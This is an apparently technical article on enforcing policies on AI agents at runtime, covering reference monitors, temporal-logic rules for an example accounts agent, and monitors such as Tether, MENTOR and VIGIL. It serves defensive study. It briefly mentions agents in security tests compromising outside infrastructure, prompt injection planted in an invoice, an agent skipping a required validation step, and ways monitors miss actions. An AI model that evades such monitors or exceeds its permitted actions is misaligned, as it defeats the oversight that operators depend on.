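# Runtime policy enforcement for AI agents with trusted hardware and formal verification

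## What it takes to enforce a policy on an AI agent

Runtime policy enforcement means checking each action of a running program against a set of rules before the action takes effect, and blocking any action that breaks a rule. Operating systems have long done this for files and memory. Here, the programs are AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with software that carries out the actions they propose. A policy states precisely which actions an agent may take, given the actions and data that came before. An enforcer checks each proposed action against the policy and can block it. An enforcer is useful only to people who have reason to trust it, and formal methods and trusted hardware both aim to provide that reason. Formal methods state the policy in mathematical language and test or prove what it rules out. Trusted hardware shields the enforcer from whoever operates the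 machine and lets outsiders check which code is running there.

Demand for such enforcement grew in 2026, after agents in security tests reached real systems outside the tests. During one test, OpenAI agents compromised infrastructure belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

### From a proposed action to a real one

A language model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, turns that text into actions. The surrounding software assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something outside the model, such as running a command. The software carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.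 The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, possibly after hundreds of tool calls. Agents access many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between agents and the servers that offer tools.

Agents affect the world mainly through tool calls (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, *When Agents Handle Secrets*, 2026). Ordinary code handles each call between the model's request and its effect, and that code can refuse the request. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for coding agents, intercepts each request to the operating system and evaluates it before the kernel executes it, so a denied operation never takes effect.

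A policy engine can decide whether to allow a command after running it, as long as it decides before the command takes effect. Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a local proxy. It then checks what the command did. If the policy permits all of it, Tether commits the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise, it discards them.

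MCP does not itself control whether an action proposed by a model takes effect. According to its specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, and implementers should build consent and access controls themselves. The July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) still describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends but does not require that a human be able to deny a call.

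### Two rules for an accounts agent

Consider an agent that works in a company's accounts department. It can read records, send messages, request human approval and make payments. The company sets two rules:

- R1: after the agent reads a confidential record, it sends no message to an outside address until a human approves.
- R2: the agent makes no payment above 10,000 without an approval of that payment in the last ten minutes.

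A list of permitted tools, the obvious way to restrict an agent, cannot enforce R1. The table shows one run in which the agent tries to send a supplier the same short query three times, and compares R1 with the only two relevant tool lists.

| Step | Proposed action | R1 | List that permits outside messages | List that forbids them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send the query to the supplier | Allow | Allow | Block, needlessly |
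| 2 | Read a confidential payroll record | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 3 | Send the same query | Block | Allow, breaking R1 | Block |
| 4 | Request approval, which a human grants | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 5 | Send the same query | Allow | Allow | Block, needlessly |

The tool call is identical at steps 1, 3 and 5. A check against a list depends only on the call, so it gives the same answer each time, but R1 requires a different answer at step 3. Listing permitted addresses or wordings doesn't help, because those are also the same in all three calls. One could remove the message tool from the list after step 2 and restore it after step 4, but then the component that edits the list would be keeping track of past steps and enforcing R1.

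Sistla and colleagues make the same point with their motivating example, in which an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and runs the identical upload command again. A policy should allow the first upload but block the second. More generally, Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that agents can cause harm through a combination of authorised actions, none of which is bad on its own.

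Rules like R1 predate AI agents. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a two-state machine for the policy "no Send after FileRead". Reading a file moves the machine from the "no file read yet" state to the "file read" state, which has no transition for a send, so the machine rejects any run that attempts one there. R1 covers only reads of confidential records and sends to outside addresses, and human approval returns the machine to its starting state. Basin et al. (2012) likewise give history-dependent access-control policies as an example of what a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs.

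R2 requires more record-keeping. The enforcer needs the payment amount, a clock, and a record of which payment each approval covers. An approval given eleven minutes ago does not count, nor does a recent approval of a different payment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an enforcer of this type, whose decisions depend on both the action and the approvals supporting it.

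An enforcer for R1 has to keep its own trace, an ordered record of what the agent has done, because it can't rely on the model or the protocol to keep this history. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, so the model may no longer have the exact record of what it read an hour earlier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions, so servers that need to connect one call with the next must now issue handles that are passed as ordinary tool arguments.

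### Training, prompts, judges and audits

Developers already have several ways to constrain an agent's behavior, and most deployed agents use more than one. These methods act on different things than enforcement does, so they provide different guarantees.

Safety training makes a model propose harmful actions less often, and its main advantage is that it works even in situations that nobody wrote a rule for. A well-trained accounts agent will rarely mail out payroll data, but no one can guarantee that it never will, especially if an attacker has planted instructions in an invoice it reads (an attack known as prompt injection). Enforcement therefore assumes that the agent may propose harmful actions. *Agenra* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, aims to block calls that violate the policy even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

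Instructions in the prompt are weaker still, because they are text that the model may disregard. Codex uses both written instructions and an enforcement mechanism. Its software adds a message to the prompt describing which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user for permission. The message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it relative to other text. Codex also runs shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can access. The sandbox still applies if the model disregards the message. Without it, the limits would depend on the model choosing to follow the message.

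A second model acting as judge comes closer to enforcement, because it reads each proposed action and can stop it. Sistla and colleagues note that many production agents use such judges, and that judges can assess high-level intent but are probabilistic and themselves open to prompt injection. Because judges are probabilistic, the chance of at least one miss grows over a long run. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge misses one harmful call in a hundred and that its misses are independent. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, and the correlation can help an attacker, who may find one wording that works and reuse it.

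Many systems combine a model judge with fixed rules. AgentBouncer applies a fixed profile first, sends requests the profile does not cover to a model, and stores the model's verdicts for the rest of the run. *NOMOS* (2026) describes another hybrid, VeriGuard, which proves properties of its policy code in advance but relies on a language model at every check to fit the agent's data to the policy's arguments. The proof covers only what the code does with its inputs, so if the model labels an outside address as internal, correct code will still allow the message.

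Auditing a log of tool calls after the fact lets a company find out what went wrong, assign blame and repair the rules, while blocking almost none of the agent's work. It cannot recall a message already sent outside the company. TRACE, a specification for hardware-backed records of agent activity that the Linux Foundation now governs, produces what Infosecurity Magazine likens to a tamper-resistant receipt. OPAQUE, which developed TRACE and sells the kind of technology it relies on, cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence of the need for such records, arguing that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. The argument is sound despite OPAQUE's commercial interest, but recording a payment that breaks R2 does not prevent the payment.

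An enforcer's guarantee is narrower than any of these but much firmer. No run will violate the rules as written, whatever the model outputs. However, enforcement is rigid. At step 3 in the table, R1 blocks the agent's message even though it repeats the one sent at step 1 word for word and so leaks nothing. Schneider's work explains why this rigidity is hard to avoid. Whether information has flowed from a record into a message depends on what the message would have been had the record been different, which a mechanism that monitors a single run cannot determine. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule than the one people have in mind. *Kairos* (2026) adds that authorisation often depends on intentions that no one can specify in advance, so an enforcer that can only answer yes or no must err towards refusing legitimate work or towards releasing attacks. It proposes holding doubtful effects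 at the boundary and releasing them later.

Fixed rules don't cover some attacks. Sistla and colleagues set aside "purely semantic" attacks, which break no rule about where data flows and which no formal guardrail could stop without making the agent useless. For example, if the accounts agent pays 9,000 to a fraudulent supplier, neither R1 nor R2 applies. A model judge might detect the fraud, so it is worth keeping, but its verdicts are not guarantees.

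### Anderson's three requirements

The guarantee holds only if the enforcer meets certain conditions, and the standard list is more than fifty years old. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried that a malicious user with legitimate access would write a program to take over the machine. An agent that has just read a hostile web page poses a similar risk, since it holds real credentials and its next request may serve an attacker.

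*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of the types of reference its user is authorised to make. R1 also depends on the order of events, which is a later complication. The mechanism had to meet three requirements, each of which concerns a different part of the subject: it must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

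The "always invoked" requirement concerns coverage, the share of relevant actions that the enforcer can observe and decide on. Anderson reasoned that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other requirements too. His example was the HIS 635, a mainframe whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. Programs called the operating system's supervisor to read or write data, and most of the supervisor ran with the check switched off. Codex has a similar gap. Its sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and Bolin writes that tools from MCP servers are responsible for their own guardrails. An accounts agent with a shell as a fifth tool could send mail by running a command, and an enforcer that watched only the message tool would record the run as compliant.

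Whether a tamper-proof enforcer needs trusted hardware depends on who might alter it. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) speaks of alteration by program or by hand. Ordinary separation gives considerable protection against alteration by the agent's own programs. The enforcer in *Causality Laundering* (2026), a proxy between the agent and its MCP tools, runs in a separate process, so the agent cannot change the rules or the record of past calls, but the machine's administrator can change both. Anderson left physical protection of the computer outside his concept, which made sense for an Air Force that guarded its own machine rooms. Companies now commonly rent their machines, and Forough and colleagues point out that a sufficiently privileged adversary, such as a compromised cloud operator, can silently bypass any software-only defence. Trusted execution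 environments address this problem by isolating code and memory from the machine's operator. The company itself may also be the problem, since a bank that relies on R2 cannot see whether the company's accounts department has turned it off. Attestation addresses this by providing a signed report of which code is running.

The third requirement calls for formal verification. Anderson's second volume equates "small enough" with being capable of proof of correctness, and the first explains why testing alone is not enough. Teams of experts had attacked standard commercial systems and systems supposedly modified to be secure, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson wrote that even a failed attack would leave a system's security unknown, because the outcome depends on the attackers' skill. The supervisor of the HIS 635 and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions,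 far too many to check completely. A large language model is even harder to check, so a model judge cannot be a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, however well it scores. A rule such as R1 needs very little code. Temporal logic can express it exactly, model checking can search for runs that evade it, and a proof assistant can verify the component that applies it.

Such a proof may cover only part of a real system. Tether's policy engine is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the paper proves general properties of the engine, for instance that a denied action leaves the engine's record of the system unchanged. But the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold, also includes the operating system's kernel, the system-call tracer, the file-system overlay, the network proxy, the code that infers what each command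 did, and Lean's compiler. The trusted computing base as a whole is too large to meet Anderson's size requirement, although the verified part is small enough.

An enforcer could meet all three requirements and the accounts agent could still do damage, because none of them concerns the content of the policy. For example, two payments of 6,000 to the same account satisfy R2. *Agenra* notes that the monitor cannot enforce an intended requirement that is missing from the policy. It also describes a subtler failure, in which a compromised directory returns the wrong address while the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly. R1 depends on this kind of lookup, since somebody has to tell the monitor which addresses are outside and which records are confidential.

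## Writing a policy as a rule about sequences of actions

People can follow R1 and R2 as written, but both are ambiguous, and an enforcer needs a version with only one interpretation. The usual way to write one is in temporal logic, which adds operators for order and time to ordinary logic. Its best-known form, linear temporal logic (LTL), dates from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. A survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language for verifying agents built on language models.

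### Traces and temporal operators

An LTL formula is true or false of a trace. The accounts agent's trace is a sequence of events, such as reading a record, receiving an approval, sending a message or making a payment. An action enters the trace only when it takes effect, so a blocked message does not appear there.

LTL describes events through atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at a given step. R1 uses three: read_confidential is true when the agent reads a confidential record, send_outside is true when it sends a message to an outside address, and approve is true when a human grants approval. To keep the examples simple, each step contains one event.

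Formulas combine propositions using "not", "and", "or", "→" (if... then) and the temporal operators below.

| Operator | Meaning at the current step |
|---|---|
| next p | p is true at the next step |
| eventually p | p is true now or at some later step |
| always p | p is true now and at every later step |
| p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| p weak-until q | the same as "until", except that q may never happen if p stays true forever |
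| previously p | p was true at the step before |
| once p | p is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| p since q | q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that |

The first five operators refer to the future and the last three to the past. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) uses only next, eventually, always and until in its rules for agents. Past operators add no expressive power, since any LTL rule that uses them has an equivalent that uses only future operators. They are useful because an enforcer can evaluate them from events it has already recorded. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) similarly restricts its rule language, so a rule can refer to the output of an earlier tool call but not to that of the current call or a later one.

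### R1 as a formula and as a machine

In this notation, R1 becomes:

`always (send_outside → not ((not approve) since read_confidential))`

The inner part, "(not approve) since read_confidential", is true if the agent has read a confidential record and no human has approved anything after that read. The whole formula requires this condition to be false whenever the agent sends a message outside.

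One can also write R1 with future operators, as `always (read_confidential → ((not send_outside) weak-until approve))`. The operator has to be weak-until because, with plain until, a run in which nobody grants approval would break the rule even if the agent sent nothing. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses weak-until for the same reason. It enforces written procedures on agents, and one of its examples forbids booking a trip until the agent has checked the distance.

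The formula settles questions the English version left open. Under this formula, one approval lets the agent send any number of messages with any content, including the payroll data, until it next reads a confidential record. A company that wants a separate approval for each message needs a different formula. The simpler rule `always (send_outside → once approve)` would accept an approval that a human gave before the agent read the record. The `once` operator works better when each approval specifies what it covers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to require an earlier approval for each destructive action.

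An enforcer doesn't need to reread the whole trace to evaluate R1. Let u be the value of the inner condition. After each event, the enforcer computes:

`u now = read_confidential or (u before and not approve)`

A single bit, u, therefore records all the history needed to apply R1. Its two values correspond to the two states of a machine like Schneider's, Clear (u is false) and Restricted (u is true).

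| State | Confidential read | Approval | Outside message | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Move to Restricted | Stay | Allow and stay | Stay |
| Restricted | Stay | Move to Clear | Block | Stay |

The order of events can determine whether the enforcer allows an action. Suppose the agent reads a payroll record, a human grants approval, and the agent then tries to email an outside auditor. The read moves the machine from Clear to Restricted and the approval moves it back, so the enforcer allows the email. If the approval comes before the read, it leaves the machine in Clear. The read then moves the machine to Restricted, and the enforcer blocks the same email.

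Someone still has to translate the company's written rules into formulas, which is difficult even for experts. MENTOR uses language models for this. One model translates the rules, while another writes sample traces and labels each as compliant or not. Ordinary code then compares the formulas' results with the labels, and the models revise until the two agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. Both models could misread the same rule, so agreement is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge.

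### Amounts, approvals and clocks

R2 forbids payments above 10,000 without an approval of that payment in the last ten minutes. Plain LTL has no convenient way to express this, because its propositions carry no data and it counts steps instead of minutes. It would need a separate proposition for every possible payment, and the number of possible payments is unlimited.

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds what is missing. "First-order" means that formulas can contain variables and phrases such as "for every payment", and "metric" means that temporal operators can carry time limits. R2 becomes:

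`always, for every payment p: (pay(p) and amount(p) > 10,000) → once[within 10 minutes] approve(p)`

The time limit excludes approvals that are too old, and the variable p excludes approvals of other payments. p must stand for the whole payment order, including the payee and the amount. If it stood only for an invoice number, the agent could get approval for 12,000 and then pay 120,000 on the same invoice.

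Kekatos and colleagues argue that rules for agents often have this form. Their example rules depend on who a payee is, whether a user consented within the last 24 hours, or how often the agent operated a device in the last six hours.

MENTOR keeps LTL for the order of events but attaches parameters to the propositions, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto to Montreal. It checks other conditions on a call's arguments, such as the class of a flight, with a constraint solver, a program that determines whether conditions on numbers and text can all be true together.

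These richer rules need more memory. An enforcer for R1 stores one bit, while an enforcer for R2 has to store every approval from the last ten minutes. If R2 had no time limit, the enforcer would have to keep unused approvals indefinitely. Schneider gives an example of a rule that needs unlimited memory, in which a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, but he judges that real security policies need only modest amounts. Sums are still relevant to the accounts agent, because R2 does not stop it from splitting a large payment into smaller ones. Preventing this requires adding up payments over a period, for which MFOTL needs a further extension.

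### Verdicts on unfinished runs

LTL usually describes infinite traces, but an enforcer has to decide while the run is still going on. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by allowing three verdicts on an unfinished trace:

- Violated: the trace breaks the rule however it continues.
- Satisfied: the trace obeys the rule however it continues.
- Undecided: some continuations obey the rule and others break it.

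R1 is undecided until the agent sends a forbidden message, which violates it. It can never be satisfied partway through a run, because the agent could always read another record and send another message. By contrast, the rule "(not send_outside) until approve" is satisfied once a human approves, provided the agent has sent nothing outside before then. After that, a monitor can stop checking it.

An enforcer of R1 or R2 allows an action if adding it to the trace would leave the verdict undecided, and blocks it if the verdict would change to violated.

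However, some rules can't be decided from any finite trace, such as the rule that every complaint eventually gets an answer. An open complaint could still be answered, and a run with no open complaints could produce a new one that goes unanswered. A more informative scheme splits "undecided" according to whether the trace would comply if it ended now. This suits agents, because their runs do end. MENTOR treats an agent's declaration that it is done as the end of the trace, so a duty still open at that point counts as a violation.

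### What an enforcer can achieve by stopping a program

The rule about complaints differs in kind from R1 and R2. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, give the standard definitions of the two kinds:

- A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can comply.
- A rule is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that complies.

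R1 and R2 are safety properties, because nothing that happens later can undo a forbidden message or payment. "The agent eventually files the report" is a liveness property, because the agent can still file the report no matter how long it has delayed. Many rules are neither, but every rule about single traces combines a safety property and a liveness property, as in "file the report and never pay a blacklisted supplier".

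Schneider proved that an enforcer that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. The enforcer observes a single run, so whether a run obeys the rule must depend on that run alone. It can't observe future steps, and the program might halt at any moment, so it can't allow a violation that later steps might correct. Finally, it must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

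The result also covers enforcers that refuse a single tool call and let the agent try something else, which is how most enforcers for agents work. Schneider found that notifying the program of a violation instead of stopping it does not make more policies enforceable. He also showed that several enforcers running side by side enforce all their policies, so a company can use separate enforcers for R1 and R2.

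Not every safety property is enforceable, however. Schneider's example is a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The violation happens at a definite moment, but an enforcer cannot prevent it, because time keeps passing even if the program stops. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, it becomes enforceable.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) turned this observation into a general test. They distinguish actions that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A safety property is enforceable only if every violation happens at an action the enforcer can prevent. For example, an enforcer can block logins for three time units after a failed attempt, but it cannot make a system deliver something within three time units of a request.

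R2 passes the test even though it mentions time, because only a payment can violate it. "File the report by five o'clock on Friday" fails because the violation happens when the deadline passes. Basin and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can determine enforceability for any policy that a finite-state machine can express, although this can take a great deal of computation for large policies. No such algorithm exists for context-free languages, a broader class that includes rules about arbitrarily deep nesting.

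### Enforcers that hold, add or replace actions

An enforcer that can do more than refuse actions can enforce some liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues require any enforcer to be sound, meaning that everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs intact. Without the transparency requirement, an enforcer that blocked everything would count as enforcing almost any policy.

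They then studied edit automata, enforcers that can hold back a program's actions and insert actions of their own. The enforcer can make each action appear to have been carried out while storing it, then release the stored actions once the sequence complies. In one of their examples, the policy requires any program that takes an action to eventually perform an audit. The enforcer holds back every action until the audit happens.

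The same technique works for "the agent eventually files the report", but it doesn't guarantee that the report gets filed. The enforcer holds back the accounts agent's actions, and they take effect only if the agent files the report. The proof also requires that doing nothing counts as compliance.

The technique relies on moments when all the actions so far comply with the policy. Ligatti and colleagues show that it works for every safety property and some liveness properties, but not for the rule that a program eventually closes every file it opens. A program that never stops could open each new file before closing the last one. It would eventually close every file, but at least one would always be open, so the enforcer would never release any actions.

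There are also practical limits on which actions an enforcer can delay or insert. It can hold back file changes, as Tether does, but it can't simulate sending an email if the agent then needs to read the reply. It also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on timing, such as a payment at the current exchange rate. Finally, it can't insert actions it can't perform. For the accounts agent, it could submit a blank report but could not write a correct one, and it should not be able to grant human approval.

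Shields are another kind of enforcer, often used in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how to compute a shield from a safety property and a model of the agent's surroundings. The computation treats the agent and its surroundings as players in a game. It finds the actions after which the agent can still satisfy the property, however the surroundings respond within the limits of the model. A pre-shield removes all other actions before the agent chooses, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

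Planning ahead can prevent dead ends that checking one action at a time would miss. Suppose the accounts agent must send a supplier a notice after each payment before it may finish. It makes a payment, then reads a payroll record before sending the notice. R1 now blocks the notice until a human approves it, and if nobody does, the agent can't finish without breaking a rule. An enforcer that checks only whether the current action breaks a rule would allow the read. A shield that accounted for the chance that nobody would approve the notice would make the agent send it before reading the record.

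MENTOR applies this idea to language-model agents. It computes in advance which calls are unsafe and which make progress on open duties. When it blocks a call, it suggests what the agent could do instead. If it has access to the model's word-by-word output, it can prevent the model from writing an unsafe call at all. It also stops the agent from declaring itself done while a duty remains open, so the accounts agent could not declare a run finished before filing its report. The agent could still run out of time or money, or keep taking permitted steps that make no progress on the duty.

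How well a shield works depends on its model of the agent's surroundings. MENTOR uses a coarse model that tracks only the outcomes of tool calls that matter to the rules. A shield for the accounts agent might likewise record only whether a call succeeded and whether a human approved. That is enough for the example above, but not for a rule that depends on how a supplier reacts to a message.

### Leaks and misleading messages

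Even these enforcers cannot enforce some rules. For example, a policy might protect confidential records by requiring the agent to send the same outside messages in any two runs that differ only in what those records contain. Suppose the agent begins a message "Thank you for your invoice" when the wage bill has risen and "Thanks for your invoice" when it has fallen. Either message is harmless alone, but a recipient who knows the code learns whether the wage bill rose or fell. Detecting the leak requires comparing the two runs. Computer scientists call a rule about sets of traces a hyperproperty. LTL formulas describe one trace at a time, so they cannot express such rules in general.

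Blocking can even create a leak. Schneider points out that a set of runs may reveal nothing even though a subset of it does. For example, if an enforcer blocked a routine message only when a payroll record contained a bonus, the missing message would reveal the bonus. R1 avoids this problem because its decisions don't depend on what the records contain. A rule based on labels that follow confidential data through the system can block fewer harmless messages than R1, but it too is stricter than the real requirement.

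The rule "Do not mislead the customer" can easily be written as `always not mislead`, but no event in the trace corresponds to "mislead". A message can mislead by omission, and whether it does may depend on what the customer already believes. Kekatos and colleagues place rules about the meaning of free text outside the scope of their method. The method can at most react to the text being sent.

A company could replace the rule with one about observable events, such as "quote no price the agent has not looked up in the current price list during this run". This rule is enforceable but covers only one way of misleading people. Alternatively, a language model could label each message as misleading or not, and the enforcer could apply the formula to the labels. MENTOR similarly uses a language model to turn the user's request and the results of tool calls into labelled events. Although the enforcer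 applies the formula exactly, the guarantee is only as reliable as the language model's labels.

Schneider notes that even a simple rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way a program can send one. Engineers can search the system to list those ways, but there is no comparable list of the ways to mislead a customer.

### Policies as functions of the path

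*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a more general way to define policies that does not use temporal logic. Each policy is a function π(A, P, s*, Σ), where A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the sequence of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is information shared across all the organisation's agents. The function outputs a number from 0 to 1, which is meant to be the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce each decision.

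R1 is easy to write as a function that returns 1 if s* is an outside message and the path contains a confidential read with no later approval, and 0 otherwise. The shared information also allows rules that can't be checked from any single agent's path. For example, a policy can stop an advisory agent that has read about a pending deal from passing work to a trading agent.

According to the abstract, prompts and static access control are both special cases of this framework. For access control, this is correct but unsurprising. A list of permitted tools depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action, and a policy that can also take the path as input is free to ignore it. The more useful point is that a function that ignores the path cannot enforce a rule that depends on it, as the accounts agent's query to its supplier illustrated.

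The claim about prompts is wrong and contradicts the body of the paper, which calls prompting "not a case at all". No choice of π can reproduce what a prompt does, because a prompt changes which actions the agent is likely to propose, while a policy function evaluates an action after the agent has proposed it.

Kaptein and colleagues also call runtime evaluation the general case. It is more general than access control, but Schneider's limit still applies. If the enforcer only blocks an action whenever the function returns 1, it decides from past events and one proposed action, so it can enforce only safety properties. Adding Σ lets the enforcer observe the combined trace of many agents, but that is still a single trace. The framework therefore cannot ensure that the agent files its report or that two runs with different secrets look the same to an observer.

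The paper combines the scores of several policies as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)..., which gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65. If all ten respond to the same minor concern, the true probability could be as low as 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that many low scores could add up to block an action that no single policy would block, and note that nobody yet has the data to check the scores against actual violations.

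The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes a policy engine made by Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. The engine treats the scores as severity ratings. The authors expect most policies in practice to be yes-or-no rules, which do not need probabilities.

The definition separates what a policy may depend on from the language used to write it, which is its main strength. A policy can be any computable function, including rules with sums and counts that are awkward in temporal logic. This makes policies harder to analyse, because no algorithm can determine in general whether two programs enforce the same rule. LTL is more restrictive, but algorithms can determine whether two LTL formulas are equivalent or whether a set of them is contradictory. The examples in the paper show why such checks are useful. One policy blocks a high-risk agent's external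 action if no human approval appears anywhere earlier in the path. It would allow the email that R1 blocks, where the approval came before the agent read the payroll record.

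## Monitors that check such rules while the agent runs

R1 refers to confidential reads and outside messages, but an agent produces calls such as `send_message(to="orders@supplier.example", body=...)`. A monitor has to connect the two before it can apply the rule. Consider the accounts agent just after it has read the payroll record, when it tries to send the supplier the same query again:

1. The software around the agent pauses the call and records it as an event in a standard form, with the type of action and its named arguments.
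2. Ordinary code works out which of the rule's propositions are true of this event. It looks up the address in the company directory, finds that it is external, and sets send_outside to true.
3. The monitor evaluates the rule from these values and its record of the past. For R1 that record is the single bit u, which is true because nobody has approved anything since the payroll read.
4. The verdict is "violated", since R1 forbids an outside message while u is true.
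5. The software refuses the call and tells the agent why, so the agent can request approval.

Step 2 sometimes has to wait for a tool's output. For example, the label that marks a record as confidential may arrive only with the record. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor, ContrAgent, that checks each result before passing it to the agent. ContrAgent can withhold a result that breaks a rule, but it can't undo what the tool has already done. When it blocks a call, it removes the call from its trace and returns a message that names the rule and, where possible, suggests a next step. It can also substitute a safe alternative or refer the call to a human.

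A single call can make several facts true at once, for example by opening a channel and placing a record on a new server. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that a monitor must give all these facts the same timestamp. If it treats them as successive events, time limits like the ten minutes in R2 drift without any error message.

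### Automata, solvers and first-order monitors

Monitors differ mainly in how they carry out step 3. ContrAgent uses automata, finite-state machines like the two-state machine for R1. In practice it keeps a formula that describes what the rest of the run must satisfy, and rewrites this formula after each event, rather than building the whole machine. Under R1, a confidential read adds the condition "no outside message until approval", and an outside message before approval reduces the formula to false. The work per event does not grow with the length of the trace.

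The monitor *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of constraint solver called an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver to check whether the facts of the trace and the rule can all be true together.

MonPoly is a first-order temporal monitor, so it accepts rules in MFOTL, the logic with variables and time limits that R2 requires. Its user writes down what a violation looks like. For R2 this is:

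`pay(p) and amount(p) > 10,000 and not once[within 10 minutes] approve(p)`

MonPoly reports every moment at which some payment p fits this description. It only reports, so other software has to pause the payment and act on the result.

| Engine | Example | What it keeps between calls | Can it express R2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | ContrAgent | The remaining formula, plus counters and stored values | Only if the code in step 2 matches approvals to payments |
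| SMT solver | VIGIL | The whole trace | It can match approvals to payments, but its events carry no clock times |
| First-order temporal monitor | MonPoly | Past events that could still affect a verdict | Yes |

All three can express R1. Engines that support the same rule should give the same verdict on the same events. Kekatos and colleagues confirmed this for one rule by checking the same events with MonPoly, a version of MonPoly with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and DejaVu, which independent developers built on a different algorithm. Each monitor reported the same 347 violations.

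### How VIGIL turns a rule into a solver query

VIGIL checks agents that use skills, which are reusable bundles of instructions, scripts and tools. Skills often come with written rules, such as "validate this file before using it", but usually nothing enforces them. In one example from Li and colleagues, an agent processes dashcam video for a self-driving car. The rules require it to validate its estimate of the camera's motion before using the estimate to pick out moving objects, but it skips the validation. Each call is permitted on its own and the final output passes its format check, so the missing step can be detected only from the history of calls.

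VIGIL reduces each tool call to an action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a limited excerpt of its output. Its policy language then offers six forms of rule:

- Absence: an event never happens.
- Precedence: an event happens only after some other event.
- Response: an event is always followed by some other event.
- Bounded response: the same, but within a fixed number of events.
- Resolution: any problem is put right by the end of the run.
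- Until: after a trigger, a forbidden event cannot happen until a resolving event does.

A rule can use a variable to require that two events involve the same value, so that validating one file does not permit using another. Rules that fit none of the forms can combine "always" with "at some earlier point" and "at some later point".

R1 has the last of the six forms, with a confidential read as the trigger, an outside message as the forbidden event and approval as the resolving event. In the accounts agent's run, event 1 is the first message to the supplier, event 2 is the payroll read, and event 3 is the message now waiting for a decision. VIGIL lists these facts and their order, and adds a condition for every event e:

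`if e is a confidential read, then for every later outside message b, some event between e and b is an approval`

Because the trace is finite, "for every" becomes a series of "and"s and "some" becomes a series of "or"s, leaving a formula with no variables. For event 2, the condition requires an approval between events 2 and 3. No events occur between them, so the condition is false and the solver reports that the facts and the rule cannot both hold. VIGIL then blocks the message. If a human had granted approval after the read, the facts and the rule would be consistent and the message would go out.

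The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that conflicts with the facts. Here that set contains only the condition for event 2, which identifies the payroll read as the reason for the block. The solver is useful mainly for this explanation. Every fact has a fixed value before the solver runs, so a short program could reach the same verdict by evaluating the formula.

VIGIL runs one such query for each rule. It checks prohibitions and preconditions before the pending call executes, and duties such as "file the report" at the end of the run. It also assumes that anything absent from the trace did not happen. Under R1, a missing approval record would block a permitted message, and a missing record of a confidential read would let a forbidden one through.

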